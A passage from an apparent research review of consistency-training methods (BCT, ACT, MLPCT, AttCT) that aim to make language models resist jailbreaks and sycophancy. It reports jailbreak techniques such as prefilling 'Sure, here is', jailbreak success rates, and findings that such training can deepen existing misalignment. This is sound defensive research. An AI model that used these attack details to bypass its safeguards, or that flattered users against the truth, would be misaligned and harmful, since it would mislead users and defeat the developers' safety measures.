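BCT blocked far more jailbreaks and also refused more harmless requests that looked dangerous. Adding ACT to BCT made almost no difference, perhaps because ACT's small weight left its gradients too weak to have much effect. ACT also has fewer tokens to train on when a jailbreak adds text at the end, since the original and jailbreak prompts then share a shorter ending.

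Irpan and colleagues warn that a frozen target can make a model consistently unsafe if its answer to the plain prompt was already unsafe, so they filtered the training data. According to *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, 2026 work by David Africa and Arathi Mani confirms this danger, finding that consistency training can worsen misalignment a model already has.

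### Stable replies with moving activations

For image classifiers, Dong and colleagues had argued that a loss on the output could leave the representation unstable. Irpan and colleagues saw something similar in Gemma 3 4B, where BCT made replies more consistent while the distance between activations grew. ACT reduced the activation distance but barely changed BCT's loss. Both methods made the model less sycophantic.

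If the plotted distance is ACT's own loss, it could have grown without the two prompts' activations moving further apart in the new model. That loss compares the new model's activations on the wrapped prompt with the old model's activations on the plain one, so it would rise if BCT shifted the new model's activations for both prompts by the same amount. Measuring both prompts in the new model would show whether their activations had moved apart.

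Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, looked more closely at the internal effects. They added two more losses with frozen targets. One, MLPCT, matches the units inside the feed-forward blocks:

$$L_{MLPCT} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[1 - \cos\left(h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{wrapped}),\, h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p_{clean})\right)\right]$$

The other, AttCT, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to match how each attention head divides its attention among earlier tokens. Both methods train only the attention weights, so each feed-forward unit still computes the same function of its input. MLPCT comes close to what Dong and colleagues wanted, because it leaves the units unchanged but trains the model so that they respond to the shared content the same way with or without the wrapper. Gautam and colleagues didn't report whether people could name what the units respond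 to.

Training Gemma 3 4B with ACT, MLPCT or AttCT shifted its average activations in similar directions on 300 questions designed to provoke sycophancy. The shift from BCT was unrelated to theirs in the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks, and pointed the opposite way in deeper layers.

They then copied a single middle-layer activation from a model trained with one of the three internal losses into the original model. This recovered 78% of the accuracy gain on questions where the original had followed the user's wrong suggestion and the trained model had answered correctly. Much of the training's effect on these questions therefore passes through one place in the network.

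This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring interpretability, but it measures something else. A change that is easy to locate may make the effect of training easier to study without making the features on either side of it any easier to name. Gautam and colleagues also say they haven't established a complete causal mechanism, or shown that it holds for other models and kinds of attack.

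In their tests, the model's behaviour depended heavily on what the loss matched. In one attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "Sure, here is". BCT made this attack completely ineffective, while the three internal losses provided almost no training signal. A language model processes text from left to right, so words added after the prompt can't change its activations on the prompt. If the loss matches only those activations, it is zero before training starts.

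Consistency training can also worsen other behaviors. Using BCT to keep Gemma 3 27B calm after a user repeatedly rejected its answers raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 49% to 87%. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to stay calm and keep helping, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. BCT on jailbreaks reduced sycophancy by more than half, but jailbreaks still succeeded 51% of the time, a much weaker protection than Irpan and colleagues had found in Gemini.

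### Choices that matter for features

| Loss | What it matches | Distance | Fixed target | Source of the altered input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 loss | Last convolutional layer | Squared Euclidean | None | Attack on the output |
| Logit pairing | Logits | L² | None | Attack on the output |
| TRADES | Class probabilities | Kullback–Leibler | None | Attack on the distance |
| FARE | Image embedding | Squared Euclidean | Original encoder | Attack on the distance |
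| ACT | Residual stream | Squared Euclidean | Original model | Prepared prompts |
| MLPCT | Feed-forward units | Cosine | Original model | Prepared prompts |
| AttCT | Attention weights | Jensen–Shannon | Original model | Prepared prompts |
| BCT | Words of the reply | Cross-entropy | Original model's reply | Prepared prompts |

In theory, FARE's combination of target and attack best suits Dong and colleagues' purpose. The target preserves the representation's scale and axes, and the attack searches for the alterations that disturb it most. However, FARE matches only the final embedding, so units in earlier layers can still change. MLPCT covers units at every layer, but it uses prepared prompts and so tests far fewer alterations.

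An experiment on interpretability could start from either design. It would need the control that Dong and colleagues left out and a test of what the units or SAE features in both models respond to on plain and altered inputs. Mosbach and colleagues included such a control for logit pairing but measured only accuracy. No study of the losses in the table appears to have included both the control and the test.
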